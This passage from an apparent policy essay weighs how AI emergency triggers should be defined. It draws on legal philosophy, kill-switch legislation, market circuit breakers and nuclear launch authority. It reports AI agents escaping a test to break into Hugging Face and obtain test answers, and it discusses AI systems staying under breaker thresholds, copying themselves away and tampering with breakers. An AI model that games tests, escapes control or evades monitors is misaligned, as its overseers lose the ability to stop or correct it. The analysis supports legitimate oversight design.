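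The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart applied the idea to law. Suppose a rule bans vehicles from a park. A car is in the "core" of the rule, where everyone agrees it applies. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are in the "penumbra", where people can reasonably disagree. Hart thought legislators leave a penumbra because they can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they would want in each. For example, people who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet haven't decided whether quiet matters more than a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car until the case comes up.

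Hart believed that judges have to make a choice in the penumbra but have no similar choice in the core. A judge who may decide either way about roller skates can't decide that a bus is not a vehicle. Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, asked whether the rule would stop veterans from mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. His example suggests that a rule's purpose matters even in cases that look clear, so the core may be smaller than Hart thought, though it would still include a bus on its usual route.

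Open texture supports Schmitt's claim that legislators can't fully define an emergency in advance, but it doesn't prevent them from defining most of it. For example, an AI system that copies itself onto a stranger's servers and blocks its operators' attempts to stop it is a clear case of loss of control, just as a bus is clearly a vehicle.

### Why a rule cannot apply itself

Even a definition with no odd cases would need someone to apply it. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that if people need a second rule to tell them whether a case falls under the first, they will need a third to apply the second, and so on forever. For example, a law might order a shutdown if an AI system interferes with a stop command, and a regulation might count a delay of more than 60 seconds as interference. Someone would still have to judge whether the 60 seconds began when the operator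 pressed the button or when the system received the signal. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practice but can't learn from instructions.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who learns to add 2 repeatedly and does it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein thought rules could still be useful because most people with the same training go on in the same way without having to interpret anything. Rules therefore depend on a shared practice. An AI emergency law that has never been used has very little practice behind it, so people will probably disagree about how to apply it the first time.

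The German legal philosopher Klaus Günther, in *The Sense of Appropriateness* (1988), distinguished justifying a norm from applying it. People can justify a norm such as "keep your promises" by considering typical situations, without listing every circumstance in which a promise might be hard to keep. To apply it, they have to look at all the relevant features of the actual situation and ask which norm fits best. If you have promised to go to a party and a friend falls seriously ill that evening, you have to weigh the promise against the duty to help. Günther thought people could do this impartially and give one another reasons for their answers. That takes time, so an engineer on night duty can consider only a few features, and a fuller examination has to come later.

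These arguments support Schmitt's claim that a norm can't make a decision and that some person must. He went further, writing that the decision, viewed normatively, comes out of nothing. But the application problem affects every rule, even a parking rule. A traffic warden has to judge whether a van with two wheels on the pavement is parked there, and the need for that judgment doesn't imply that the warden has unlimited power. Schmitt's own arrangement has the same problem. A constitution that names the president as the person who decides on the exception is a rule, and somebody has to apply it if the president is under anesthetic and two deputies both claim to be in charge.

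Schmitt had earlier suggested a more modest answer in *Law and Judgment* (1912), where he argued that a judge's decision is correct if another judge would have decided the same way. This test limits judges even where the statute is unclear, and people can check a decision against it by asking other judges.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in have counted?

Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act shows how quickly events can expose a gap in a definition. The U.S. House text lists several kinds of "covered incident" but counts them only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers often try to provoke a model into sabotaging a shutdown, and they would have a reason to run fewer tests if they had to report every success to the government.

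The printed bill is dated July 13, 2026, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents that had broken into its systems. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that this was before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its models' part in it. So the drafters probably didn't know about the break-in when they wrote an exclusion that may cover it.

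The break-in arguably would not count, because it happened during what OpenAI described as "routine testing" of an internal research model. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, and one from which hundreds of agents escape is arguably not controlled. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled. OpenAI could therefore say that the agents were still taking a structured test, since they broke into Hugging Face because of that test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reads the exclusion this way and concludes that an identical event would not seem to trigger the emergency power.

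The opposite argument is that the exclusion covers only what happens inside a test, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. The company had not agreed to take part, and OpenAI acknowledged that the agents got the answers they were seeking from the company's production database. Rep. Ted Lieu's office also said in its announcement that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the incident, and a court might hesitate to read a safety law in a way that excludes its sponsors' main example. However, the same sentence goes on to mention future incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, and OpenAI never deployed the prototype mainly responsible for this one. The sponsors also had two days after OpenAI's disclosure to change the wording before they introduced the bill, and Broadband Breakfast still quotes the exclusion in its account of the introduced version.

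Counting the break-in seems the better reading of the exclusion, because otherwise a developer could avoid the law by calling almost anything a test. A bigger problem is that the bill covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means a single model, the law would not cover the prototype, because OpenAI did not offer it to anyone. Nor could it cover even a very popular model released in March 2026 until January 2027, because that model would have no revenue for 2025. If "technology" means a whole family of models, the law would cover new models immediately and might also cover the prototype.

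It is also unclear whether the agents met the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal", which sounds like a goal it had given them. But in August, it wrote that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The bill's examples include altering safety restrictions and subverting a monitoring mechanism, so the Secretary could probably have identified something the agents did that fitted the definition.

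Schmitt could fairly cite this case as evidence, because competent drafters missed an event that was already happening as they wrote. But Congress could fix the exclusion with one ordinary sentence, for instance one saying that an activity stops being a test once it affects a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. That sentence would also cover Anthropic's incidents, in which models broke into real organizations during exercises.

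### Reasonable grounds and catastrophic risk

British drafters used broad words instead of a list. Under Sobel's amendment, as printed in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the minister needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that a network or information system has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". The amendment defines this as a risk with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. It gives no numbers for any of these terms.

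Under this wording, the minister can act before a disaster occurs. The American bill also allows this in some cases, since interference with a shutdown instruction counts as an incident even if it harms nobody. But the British text uses the word "reasonable" twice, and the two uses together lower the threshold for acting. Suppose a court accepts a 50 percent chance that a risk exists as reasonable grounds for believing in it, and a 20 percent chance of disaster as a reasonable likelihood. The minister could then close a data center when the overall chance of a disaster was only 10 percent. That may be the right policy, but the phrase "catastrophic risk" doesn't convey so low a threshold. Courts don't usually turn these phrases into percentages, so the real threshold might be higher or lower.

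The phrase "reasonable grounds" lets a court review the decision without deciding whether the danger was real. A judge can ask what the minister knew at the time and whether a sensible person could have reached the same conclusion. This test suits emergencies well because it allows for honest mistakes, but it may become one of Vermeule's grey holes if judges accept any grounds the minister offers.

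Small changes in wording can greatly change what a trigger covers. The UK Parliament's August list of amendments for the House of Lords includes Lord Clement-Jones's revision of Sobel's amendment. The earlier version applied to emergencies caused by AI systems available to many people or to essential services, so it would probably not have covered a British equivalent of OpenAI's internal prototype. The Lords version also covers any AI system "operating from data centres". The minister could therefore respond to an escaped prototype, but only by closing the data center, because the power to switch off an AI system on its own still applies only to widely deployed systems.

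In the same list, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed narrowing the bill's general definition of an incident from an event "capable of having" an adverse effect to one "likely to have" one. The Hugging Face agents had gained the ability to change some of the company's source code, but nothing indicated that they would, so the event could have caused much more harm than was likely.

The British government has rejected the idea of a kill switch for a different reason, which better wording would not address. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the government argued in September that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if people elsewhere could still use or develop it.

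### What numbers leave undecided

Lieu's bill uses several numbers, and each one depends on a decision about what to measure, who measures it and when. Using numbers may therefore not avoid the arguments that words cause.

The bill covers AI systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing price of cloud computing, "as determined by the Secretary". It doesn't say whether to use the price when the system was trained or the current price. Suppose a system cost $150 million to train and prices fall by 30 percent a year. Two years later the same computing would cost about $74 million, so if current prices apply, the law could stop covering the system even though it is no less dangerous. A developer could also train a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one, and a strict count might include only the cheaper model's training.

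The trigger of $100 million in damage is hard to apply during an emergency. If an AI system shuts down a payment network for an afternoon, some customers will abandon their purchases and others will pay the next day. Economists might take months to separate the lost sales from the delayed ones. Ten deaths are easier to count when a building collapses than when a hospital loses its records and treats some patients late. These triggers also require officials to wait for the harm, so they might make more sense as conditions for a long shutdown than for the first hour's response.

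Companies can adapt to a threshold once they know it. A developer that must report incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them has a reason to look less carefully for them. An AI system could adapt too. If a circuit breaker cuts the connection when outgoing traffic passes ten gigabytes an hour, a system that has learned this can stay under the limit by sending nine. Regulators could keep some thresholds secret or vary them, but then companies and courts would find it harder to tell whether officials were following the rules.

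A damage threshold in dollars can still be useful. People may disagree about how to estimate the damage, but they will not mistake $2,000 for $100 million. A minister who wanted to shut down a company over an embarrassing chatbot would have to falsify a damage estimate that auditors could later check.

### A threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

AI developers have used triggers called capability thresholds for several years. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to take stricter precautions. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy, first published in 2023, required stronger security and restrictions on use once a model reached that threshold.

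Anthropic activated those safeguards in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. It had ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so. In one trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as those who used only the internet. That result didn't show whether they could have carried out the plans. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

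Both companies dealt with an uncertain trigger by replacing the rule "act if the model is dangerous" with "act unless we can show that it isn't". This worked fairly well because the safeguards were mostly narrow and imposed little burden. Anthropic's main restriction on users blocked certain conversations about weapons and left nearly everyone else unaffected. The same rule would be much harder to accept if the response were shutting the model down, since nobody can prove that a capable model is harmless.

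The thresholds have since become harder to use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model did so well on most of the company's automated tests of research ability that the tests no longer helped to rule out that it had reached the next threshold. Anthropic therefore relied partly on the opinions of 16 employees it surveyed, none of whom thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. In the same month, the company replaced the policy with a version that dropped the promise to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports and a public safety plan.

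A trigger that a company can rewrite is weak protection, because the company is most likely to rewrite it when it becomes expensive. Congress can also change a statute, but it must do so publicly, and the company that would benefit has no vote. The experience also suggests that any law built on particular tests would need a way to replace them every few months.

### How often an alarm has to be right

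Officials will never be certain that an alarm is real, so they need to know how much doubt they should accept. Let *p* be the probability that a crisis is real, *C* the cost of a needless halt, and *B* the net benefit of a needed one, meaning the harm it prevents minus the disruption it causes. A halt is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

*p × B > (1 − p) × C*

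Rearranging this gives the level of probability above which officials should act:

*p > C / (C + B)*

If a needless halt costs $1 million and a needed one saves $9 million, officials should order a halt when the probability that it is needed is above 10 percent. They should then expect many of their halts to be needless. An official who orders nine needless halts for every needed one breaks even and has not necessarily been careless.

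The probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on how rare crises are. Suppose a crisis occurs on 1 day in 10,000, and a detector gives an alarm on 99 percent of crisis days and 0.1 percent of quiet days. A million days would include 100 crisis days and 999,900 quiet ones. The detector would give about 99 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real. An official who has heard that the detector catches 99 percent of crises could easily assume that almost every alarm is real.

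Acting on such an alarm is still worthwhile if *B* is more than about ten times *C*. Pausing a developer's internal test for an hour might waste $10,000 of computing time, so the pause would have to prevent more than about $101,000 of harm in a real crisis. Shutting down a model that hospitals rely on might cost $50 million, so it would have to prevent more than about $505 million of harm.

Nobody knows how often serious AI crises will occur, and the answer changes a lot depending on the frequency we assume. In the table, the detector stays the same and only the frequency varies.

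| Real crises | Share of alarms that are real | Acting is worthwhile if *B* is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 1,000 | 50 percent | 1.01 times *C* |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 9 percent | 10.1 times *C* |
| 1 day in 100,000 | 1 percent | 101 times *C* |

A single detector would give a false alarm about once every 1,000 days, which most companies could tolerate. If regulators put one on each of 50 systems, the detectors would together give a false alarm about every 20 days, and staff might start switching them off.

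If a crisis could permanently end human control over AI, *B* might be so large that a 1 percent chance, or a much smaller one, would justify a halt. Taken far enough, this argument would justify a trigger that lets an official halt anything on any suspicion. But *B* includes only the harm that a halt would prevent. If a system has already copied itself abroad, switching off the original may prevent very little. *C* can also be very large, because a needless shutdown might kill patients or help a president silence critics.

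People will also disagree about *B* and *C* because they don't bear them equally. A developer bears most of the losses from a needless halt but receives only part of the benefit of a needed one, so it will tend to wait too long. An official who loses nothing from a mistaken shutdown but would lose her job after a disaster will tend to act too soon. Legislators could decide roughly what balance they want before an emergency, which would be a more useful instruction than the word "proportionate".

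### Triggers that allow for mistakes

Supporters of pre-authorization need only a definition that works in clear cases and does limited damage in unclear ones. The clear cases may be the most important. If officials can agree within minutes that a system is copying itself across the internet, it matters less that they would argue for a week about an agent that was slow to close its files.

A catch-all clause, which adds any other event of similar seriousness to a list of particular incidents, can cover some events that legislators did not foresee. Courts often read such clauses in light of the listed incidents, so the clause gives officials some freedom without letting them call a strike or a protest an AI emergency. However, a frightened court might accept a weak comparison. Legislators could reduce this risk by allowing only mild, brief measures under the catch-all clause and requiring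 one of the listed incidents for anything more drastic.

Starting with a small, reversible step makes false alarms less harmful. Suppose the first alarm only slows a system down or disconnects it for ten minutes while a second detector checks for a problem. If the second detector is as good as the first and its errors are independent, the probability of a real crisis rises from 9 percent after one alarm to 99 percent after both. Both detectors will respond in about 98 percent of real crises, so requiring the second alarm means missing very few of them.

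However, the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a security test that resembles an attack may set off both detectors. The second check would be more useful if it relied on different evidence, such as a phone call to the company that owns the computers under attack. A ten-minute interruption might also be too long for an air traffic control system, so the small first step would have to depend on what the system is used for.

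Fast review would limit the harm from a bad decision and improve the trigger, because each time a judge explains why an event did or did not meet it, officials have one more clear case to work from. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models produced no such explanation, so the next official will have to work from the same broad export law.

Somebody still has to decide in the first hour whether the trigger applies, as a decisionist can point out. But under these rules that person can impose only a brief, reversible measure and must soon give reasons to someone else.

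### Testing a trigger on old incidents

Regulators could find out how much open texture matters for a particular law before anyone has to use it. They could give 20 lawyers and duty officers the July 13 text of Lieu's bill, describe what people knew at several points in the Hugging Face break-in, and ask each participant separately whether the trigger applied at each point. The cases should also include harmless events, such as ordinary security tests and power failures, because a definition that covered everything would seem to work well if the participants saw only disasters.

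If 19 of the 20 gave the same answer, the wording would pass something like Schmitt's test from 1912, in which a decision is correct if another judge would have made it too. A split of 11 to 9 would show that the law left the choice to whoever was on duty. The participants could then discuss their reasons and repeat the exercise with new cases. Kant thought that examples sharpen judgment, so agreement might improve even if the law's wording stayed the same.

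Testing a detector takes a lot of data. If it gives no false alarms on *n* quiet days, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would therefore take 3,000 quiet days, which is about eight years for one system or 60 days for fifty similar systems. By the same reasoning, showing that a detector catches 99 percent of crises would take 300 crises without a miss. There have been far too few real crises, so testers would have to stage attacks, and staged attacks tend to resemble what the testers already expect.

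Testing triggers against old incidents has a similar weakness, because anyone can write a definition that fits an event they already know about. A fairer test would be to fix the wording of several proposed triggers now and score them against each new incident as it occurs. Legislators would redraft the triggers after every failure, as they could have done in July. If new incidents fell outside the wording as often after ten redrafts as after the first, Schmitt's pessimism about definitions would look justified, and legislators would do better to spend their time limiting what officials may do.

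## Market circuit breakers as a test of automatic halts

American stock exchanges have had rules for automatically halting trading since 1988. They set numerical triggers in advance and changed them when the results in a crash looked wrong. Their experience is the best available evidence of how automatic halts work in practice, although a stock market differs from an AI system in ways that matter.

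### Three thresholds and a price band

The market-wide rules follow the S&P 500, an index of the share prices of about 500 large American companies. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, gives three levels:

| Fall from the previous day's close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. |
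| 13 percent | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20 percent | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

If the index closes at 6,000 on Monday, trading halts on Tuesday when it falls to 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day. The exception for the last 35 minutes lets the market close in an orderly way at 4 p.m.

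Price bands do a similar job for single shares by barring trades too far above or below a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For many large companies the limit is 5 percent, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands are wider for cheaper and less heavily traded shares.

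The exchanges write these rules, and the SEC has to approve any change. On July 2, 2021, the New York Stock Exchange asked to make permanent the market-wide rules it had been using on trial. The SEC was concerned that the exchange had no plan to keep checking whether the design still worked. The exchange added such checks, and the SEC approved the rules on March 16, 2022, more than eight months after the request. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) explains that important trading firms must now take part in a test at least once a year. The exchanges must report on any halt within six months, and must review the rules after any fall of more than 5 percent, even if trading did not halt.

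### From Black Monday to the Flash Crash

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 percent. The following January, a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported that trading had partly broken down because the market had run short of buyers. The Brady report argued that it was better to plan halts than to depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents overloaded a shared service until it failed. The failure interrupted the agents, but nobody had chosen when it would happen or prepared for what came next.

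The first rules, in 1988, stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then falls of 12 and 19 percent. Because the triggers were fixed in points, the rule became far more sensitive as share prices rose. By July 1996, a 250-point fall was only about 4.5 percent. In early 1997, the exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points.

At 2:36 p.m. on October 27, 1997, the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed at 3:06, the Dow fell another 200 points, and at 3:30 the second breaker closed the market for the day. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) quotes a staff report which found that the Dow had fallen as far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945, and that there was little sign of a shortage of buyers.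 The second trigger may have encouraged selling, since traders could see that the market was close to shutting for the day. In April 1998, the exchanges replaced the point triggers with much higher ones, set at declines of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

The new trigger levels turned out to be too high. During the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. About one security in seven fell at least 10 percent below its 2:40 price, and some traded for one cent. The market-wide breaker did not trip because the Dow's fall never reached 10 percent. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, since the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30.

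A much smaller breaker did trigger that afternoon, in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's market for S&P 500 futures, which are contracts that let traders bet on where the index will go. At about 2:45, after a rapid 5 percent fall, the exchange's computers paused trading in the main contract for five seconds. Share prices began to recover at around the same time. A single case can't show that the pause caused the recovery, but if it did, a halt far too short for any human discussion can still interrupt a feedback loop among trading programs.

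After the Flash Crash, the exchanges introduced circuit breakers for single shares and later replaced them with the price bands. In 2012 the SEC also approved the current levels for market-wide halts.

### Later surprises

The price bands worked poorly on August 24, 2015. Prices dropped sharply at the opening, and the bands paused trading in individual shares and funds more than a thousand times, although the S&P 500 never fell far enough to stop the whole market. Many of the paused securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Traders find it hard to value a fund when they can't see the current prices of the shares in its basket, so pausing one security can make the prices of others less reliable. The company that calculates the S&P 500 later changed its method to use prices from all the exchanges.

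In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent move and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent move. It closed the market on January 4, the first day of trading. On January 7, trading resumed at 9:57 a.m. after the first halt, and the 7 percent trigger closed the market about three minutes later. The authorities had suspended the breaker by January 8. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, made prices slower to reflect the news, and increased speculation.

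The American rules of 2012 faced their first real test in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 set off the 7 percent breaker four times in ten days:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

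On March 16, the halt came one second after the market opened, before most shares in the index had started normal trading. In each halt, all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly.

The system still relied partly on people. Staff at the exchanges and regulators joined a conference call before each halt, and the Chicago exchange stopped its futures trading by hand after hearing the announcement on the call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. The options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. A minute's delay did little harm here, but an AI system spreading across networks might use that minute to move somewhere the halt did not reach.

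### Whether halts calm markets

The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market. The World Federation of Exchanges also found that the halts had relieved pressure, though its members run the breakers. The SEC accepted that trading had stopped and restarted as planned and that the halts seemed to have done no harm, but it called the evidence on volatility (how sharply prices move up and down) inconclusive. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no earlier trading that day for comparison. Volatility also tends to drop after the early morning even on ordinary days.

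*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found mixed effects. Just after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers widened. But people also traded more, and in particular bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

A more serious worry is that a breaker may help cause the fall that triggers it, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose you own shares and might need the money this afternoon. If the index is down 6.5 percent and trading will stop at 7, you may sell at once to avoid being locked in. If enough people do the same, their selling pushes the decline to 7 percent.

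*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to compare a market that has a circuit breaker with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. In the model, investors can't adjust what they own when news arrives during a halt, so fewer of them want to hold shares as a halt approaches, and prices have to drop further to attract buyers. The breaker therefore lowers prices and makes them more volatile, and the probability of a halt rises faster and faster as the market nears the trigger.

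They then checked the model against trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market came closer to triggering the breaker, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. But the market is near the trigger only on very bad days, and bad news also makes prices volatile, so it is hard to know how much of this the breaker caused.

The exchanges doubt that their own trigger levels have a magnet effect. On March 11, 2020, the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent without reaching the 7 percent trigger, and on the four days with halts it fell past 7 percent but settled before reaching 13. Five days are too few to decide the question, since even a strong magnet effect wouldn't appear every time. The four days with halts also aren't evidence against a magnet effect at 7 percent, because the index had already reached that trigger.

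The evidence that circuit breakers pull prices toward their triggers is stronger when a relatively small price move sets them off. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the market-wide breaker.

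Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that regulators should set wider thresholds where prices normally move more. China set a tighter threshold than the United States, even though its market was more volatile. Chen also sees no obvious sign that the American market was malfunctioning before the halts of March 2020, and thinks it might have functioned without them. He would rather have regulators look for direct evidence of disorder than rely on how far prices have fallen. Along these lines, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering the halt when volatility reaches a set level, which weakens the magnet effect in its mathematical model.

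In Chen and colleagues' model, a halt hurts people who trade to share risk but can help when many traders are speculating irrationally. Whether it does more good than harm depends on which motive dominates, and regulators can't easily measure that minutes after the market opens.

### What carries over to AI

Stock markets have several advantages as a place for automatic halts. The first is that anyone can check the trigger, a fall in the S&P 500. Between 1962 and early 2021, the index fell 7 percent or more during a day only 16 times. The exchanges could use that history to estimate how often a threshold at that level would trip, but nobody has decades of comparable records for AI agents.

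The exchanges' experience can still help engineers choose what to measure. A rule that uses a fixed number, such as ten gigabytes of outgoing traffic an hour, will become more sensitive as normal traffic grows, just as the 250-point rule did. A limit set as a multiple of last week's normal traffic would adjust to that growth, although a system could raise the limit by slowly increasing its own traffic. The exchanges also preferred an index to the price of any single fund, because one price can jump for no good reason. In December 2020, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 rose from about $365 to $378 and fell most of the way back in less than a second. For the same reason, an AI breaker should probably not depend on one server's readings.

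American exchanges also answer to a common regulator for their share-trading rules, so one signal can stop trading on all of them. AI agents may run on computers owned by dozens of companies in several countries, and a circuit breaker at one cloud provider would not stop agents on other companies' computers. This matters less in a test environment that a single developer controls entirely.

A needless halt in trading does little harm and is easy to reverse. The mistaken halts of October 1997 stopped trading for an hour in total, through a 30-minute pause and a close 30 minutes early. Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did with many of those made at absurd prices during the Flash Crash. By contrast, nobody can undo the theft of a password, and a hospital may not be able to go without its AI system for 15 minutes. A rate of false alarms that is tolerable on an exchange could therefore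 be far too high for some uses of AI.

Finally, investors react to the breaker but don't try to defeat it. The magnet effect shows that their reactions can cause trouble even when nobody means any harm. If customers knew that a cloud provider would halt an overloaded AI service at a certain level of traffic, some would rush to finish their jobs first, which would add to the traffic. An AI system trying to avoid the halt would be a harder problem, since it might copy itself elsewhere as soon as it detected readings near the limit.

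### Accidents and adversaries

This last difference is why Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidental loss of control but deliberate escalation against an adversarial system. After an accident, operators can fix the cause and reset the breaker, much as an exchange reopens. An adversarial system might stay inactive during a halt, or leave a dormant copy of itself on other people's devices. If operators then restored the connection after 15 minutes, they would face the same threat again.

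Gruetzemacher therefore proposes a series of deliberate, escalating steps against an adversary. Responders would first monitor the system more closely and isolate it, then cut off networks and computing power, and in the worst case shut down electricity supplies. Each higher step would need approval from more senior officials, and each would stay in force until checks confirmed it was safe to relax it.

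The distinction is useful, but responders may not know which kind of crisis they are facing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved like a determined attacker, but they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring a test. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two kinds can overlap. He also describes a short period in which a capable system has just escaped but has not yet spread, and is still vulnerable because it depends on computers that people can identify. The adversarial case most needs a quick response during that period, and a series of approvals may take too long.

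One way around this would be to halt automatically for the first few minutes in both cases and treat them differently at the restart. Exchanges reopen after a set time, whatever caused the fall. An AI breaker could instead keep the system halted until someone had established that the cause was an accident, and Gruetzemacher suggests that even then the system should restart in a limited "safe mode". False alarms would then take more work to resolve, because each would need an investigation.

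Gruetzemacher also argues that if someone tampers with a breaker, the system should disconnect by default. The exchanges have faced a milder form of this problem because their halts depend on one company's calculation of the S&P 500, which the New York Stock Exchange called a single point of failure. The company runs the calculation in three data centers and has promised an independent backup. A backup protects against breakdowns, but less well against an intelligent system that can locate both copies.

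### Central bank money without a meeting

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, propose an automatic response that pays out money instead of halting trading. When a shock hits, each bank must choose whether to wait or sell its risky assets before the others do. The first to sell gets the best price, and the last may go bankrupt. Danielsson and Uthemann expect banks to leave more of these choices to AI systems, which would often absorb small shocks but would all sell together in a large one. A crisis that used to take days or weeks could then take minutes or hours.

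Central banks usually decide case by case whether to lend to troubled banks. Danielsson and Uthemann want them to commit in advance to lending that starts automatically when certain market indicators reach set levels. Some non-bank firms might also need access. To discourage reckless borrowing, central banks could decide in advance what collateral they would accept and lend less than it was worth.

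In their view, keeping a person in charge of the decision could make matters worse. If a bank's AI system predicts that the central bank will respond too slowly, it makes sense to sell immediately, and that alone may cause the crisis. The magnet effect works in nearly the opposite way. An approaching halt makes waiting risky because investors may be unable to sell later, whereas a guaranteed loan makes waiting safer. Expectations about an automatic rule can therefore hasten a crisis or prevent it, depending on what the rule does for those who wait.

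But Danielsson and Uthemann also stress that every financial crisis differs from earlier ones, and that the data needed to foresee it does not exist until too late. A threshold based on old crises might not be triggered by the next one, just as the Flash Crash did not trigger the 10 percent breaker. They expect central banks to need a second kind of automatic facility, in which the central bank's own AI system chooses the response. This would be more flexible than a fixed threshold, but a legislature would know less about what it was approving. By their own argument, AI is also least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when the decision matters most.

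### Rules that people kept rewriting

The history of market circuit breakers partly supports Schmitt. The rules in force in 1997 halted trading when there was little need, the 1998 rules did not halt trading during the Flash Crash, and nobody had planned for price bands to trip so often on one morning in 2015. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American stock exchanges stayed closed until September 17. No fall in prices had set off a breaker, so people had to make that decision.

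None of this required a sovereign, though. The people who closed the exchanges in 2001 had no power to suspend the constitution. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges and the SEC changed the circuit breakers' trigger levels through an ordinary procedure, with published reasons. Chinese officials switched off their breaker within days, which a decisionist could cite as proof that someone always has the last word, but abandoning a trading rule is a very small decision compared with what Schmitt had in mind.

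On March 16, 2020, the rules of 2012 halted the American stock market one second after it opened, which Schmitt's sovereign could not have done. The halt could come that quickly because people had argued about the thresholds for years beforehand. It remains uncertain how much it helped.

The exchanges could improve their rules because they were able to reopen the market after every failure. AI developers could likewise revise a circuit breaker after most incidents of the kind seen so far. But a breaker meant to prevent a permanent loss of control would have to work in its first version, and the American exchanges needed 24 years and several failures to arrive at their current one.

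## Nuclear launch authority as a test of decisions in minutes

The stock exchanges fixed their circuit breakers after seeing them fail, but nobody can improve a nuclear launch system that way. American planners have had to learn from argument, rehearsal and false alarms instead. In the system they settled on, staffs prepare the possible strikes years ahead, and one person decides within minutes whether to order one.

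### How a president would order a launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this "sole authority" to Harry Truman, who took control of the atomic bomb in August 1945 after officials had largely arranged its first use without him. The National Security Council put the policy in writing in 1948. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), neither Congress nor the military can overrule a launch order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS expects legal doubts to lead to consultation more often than to refusal.

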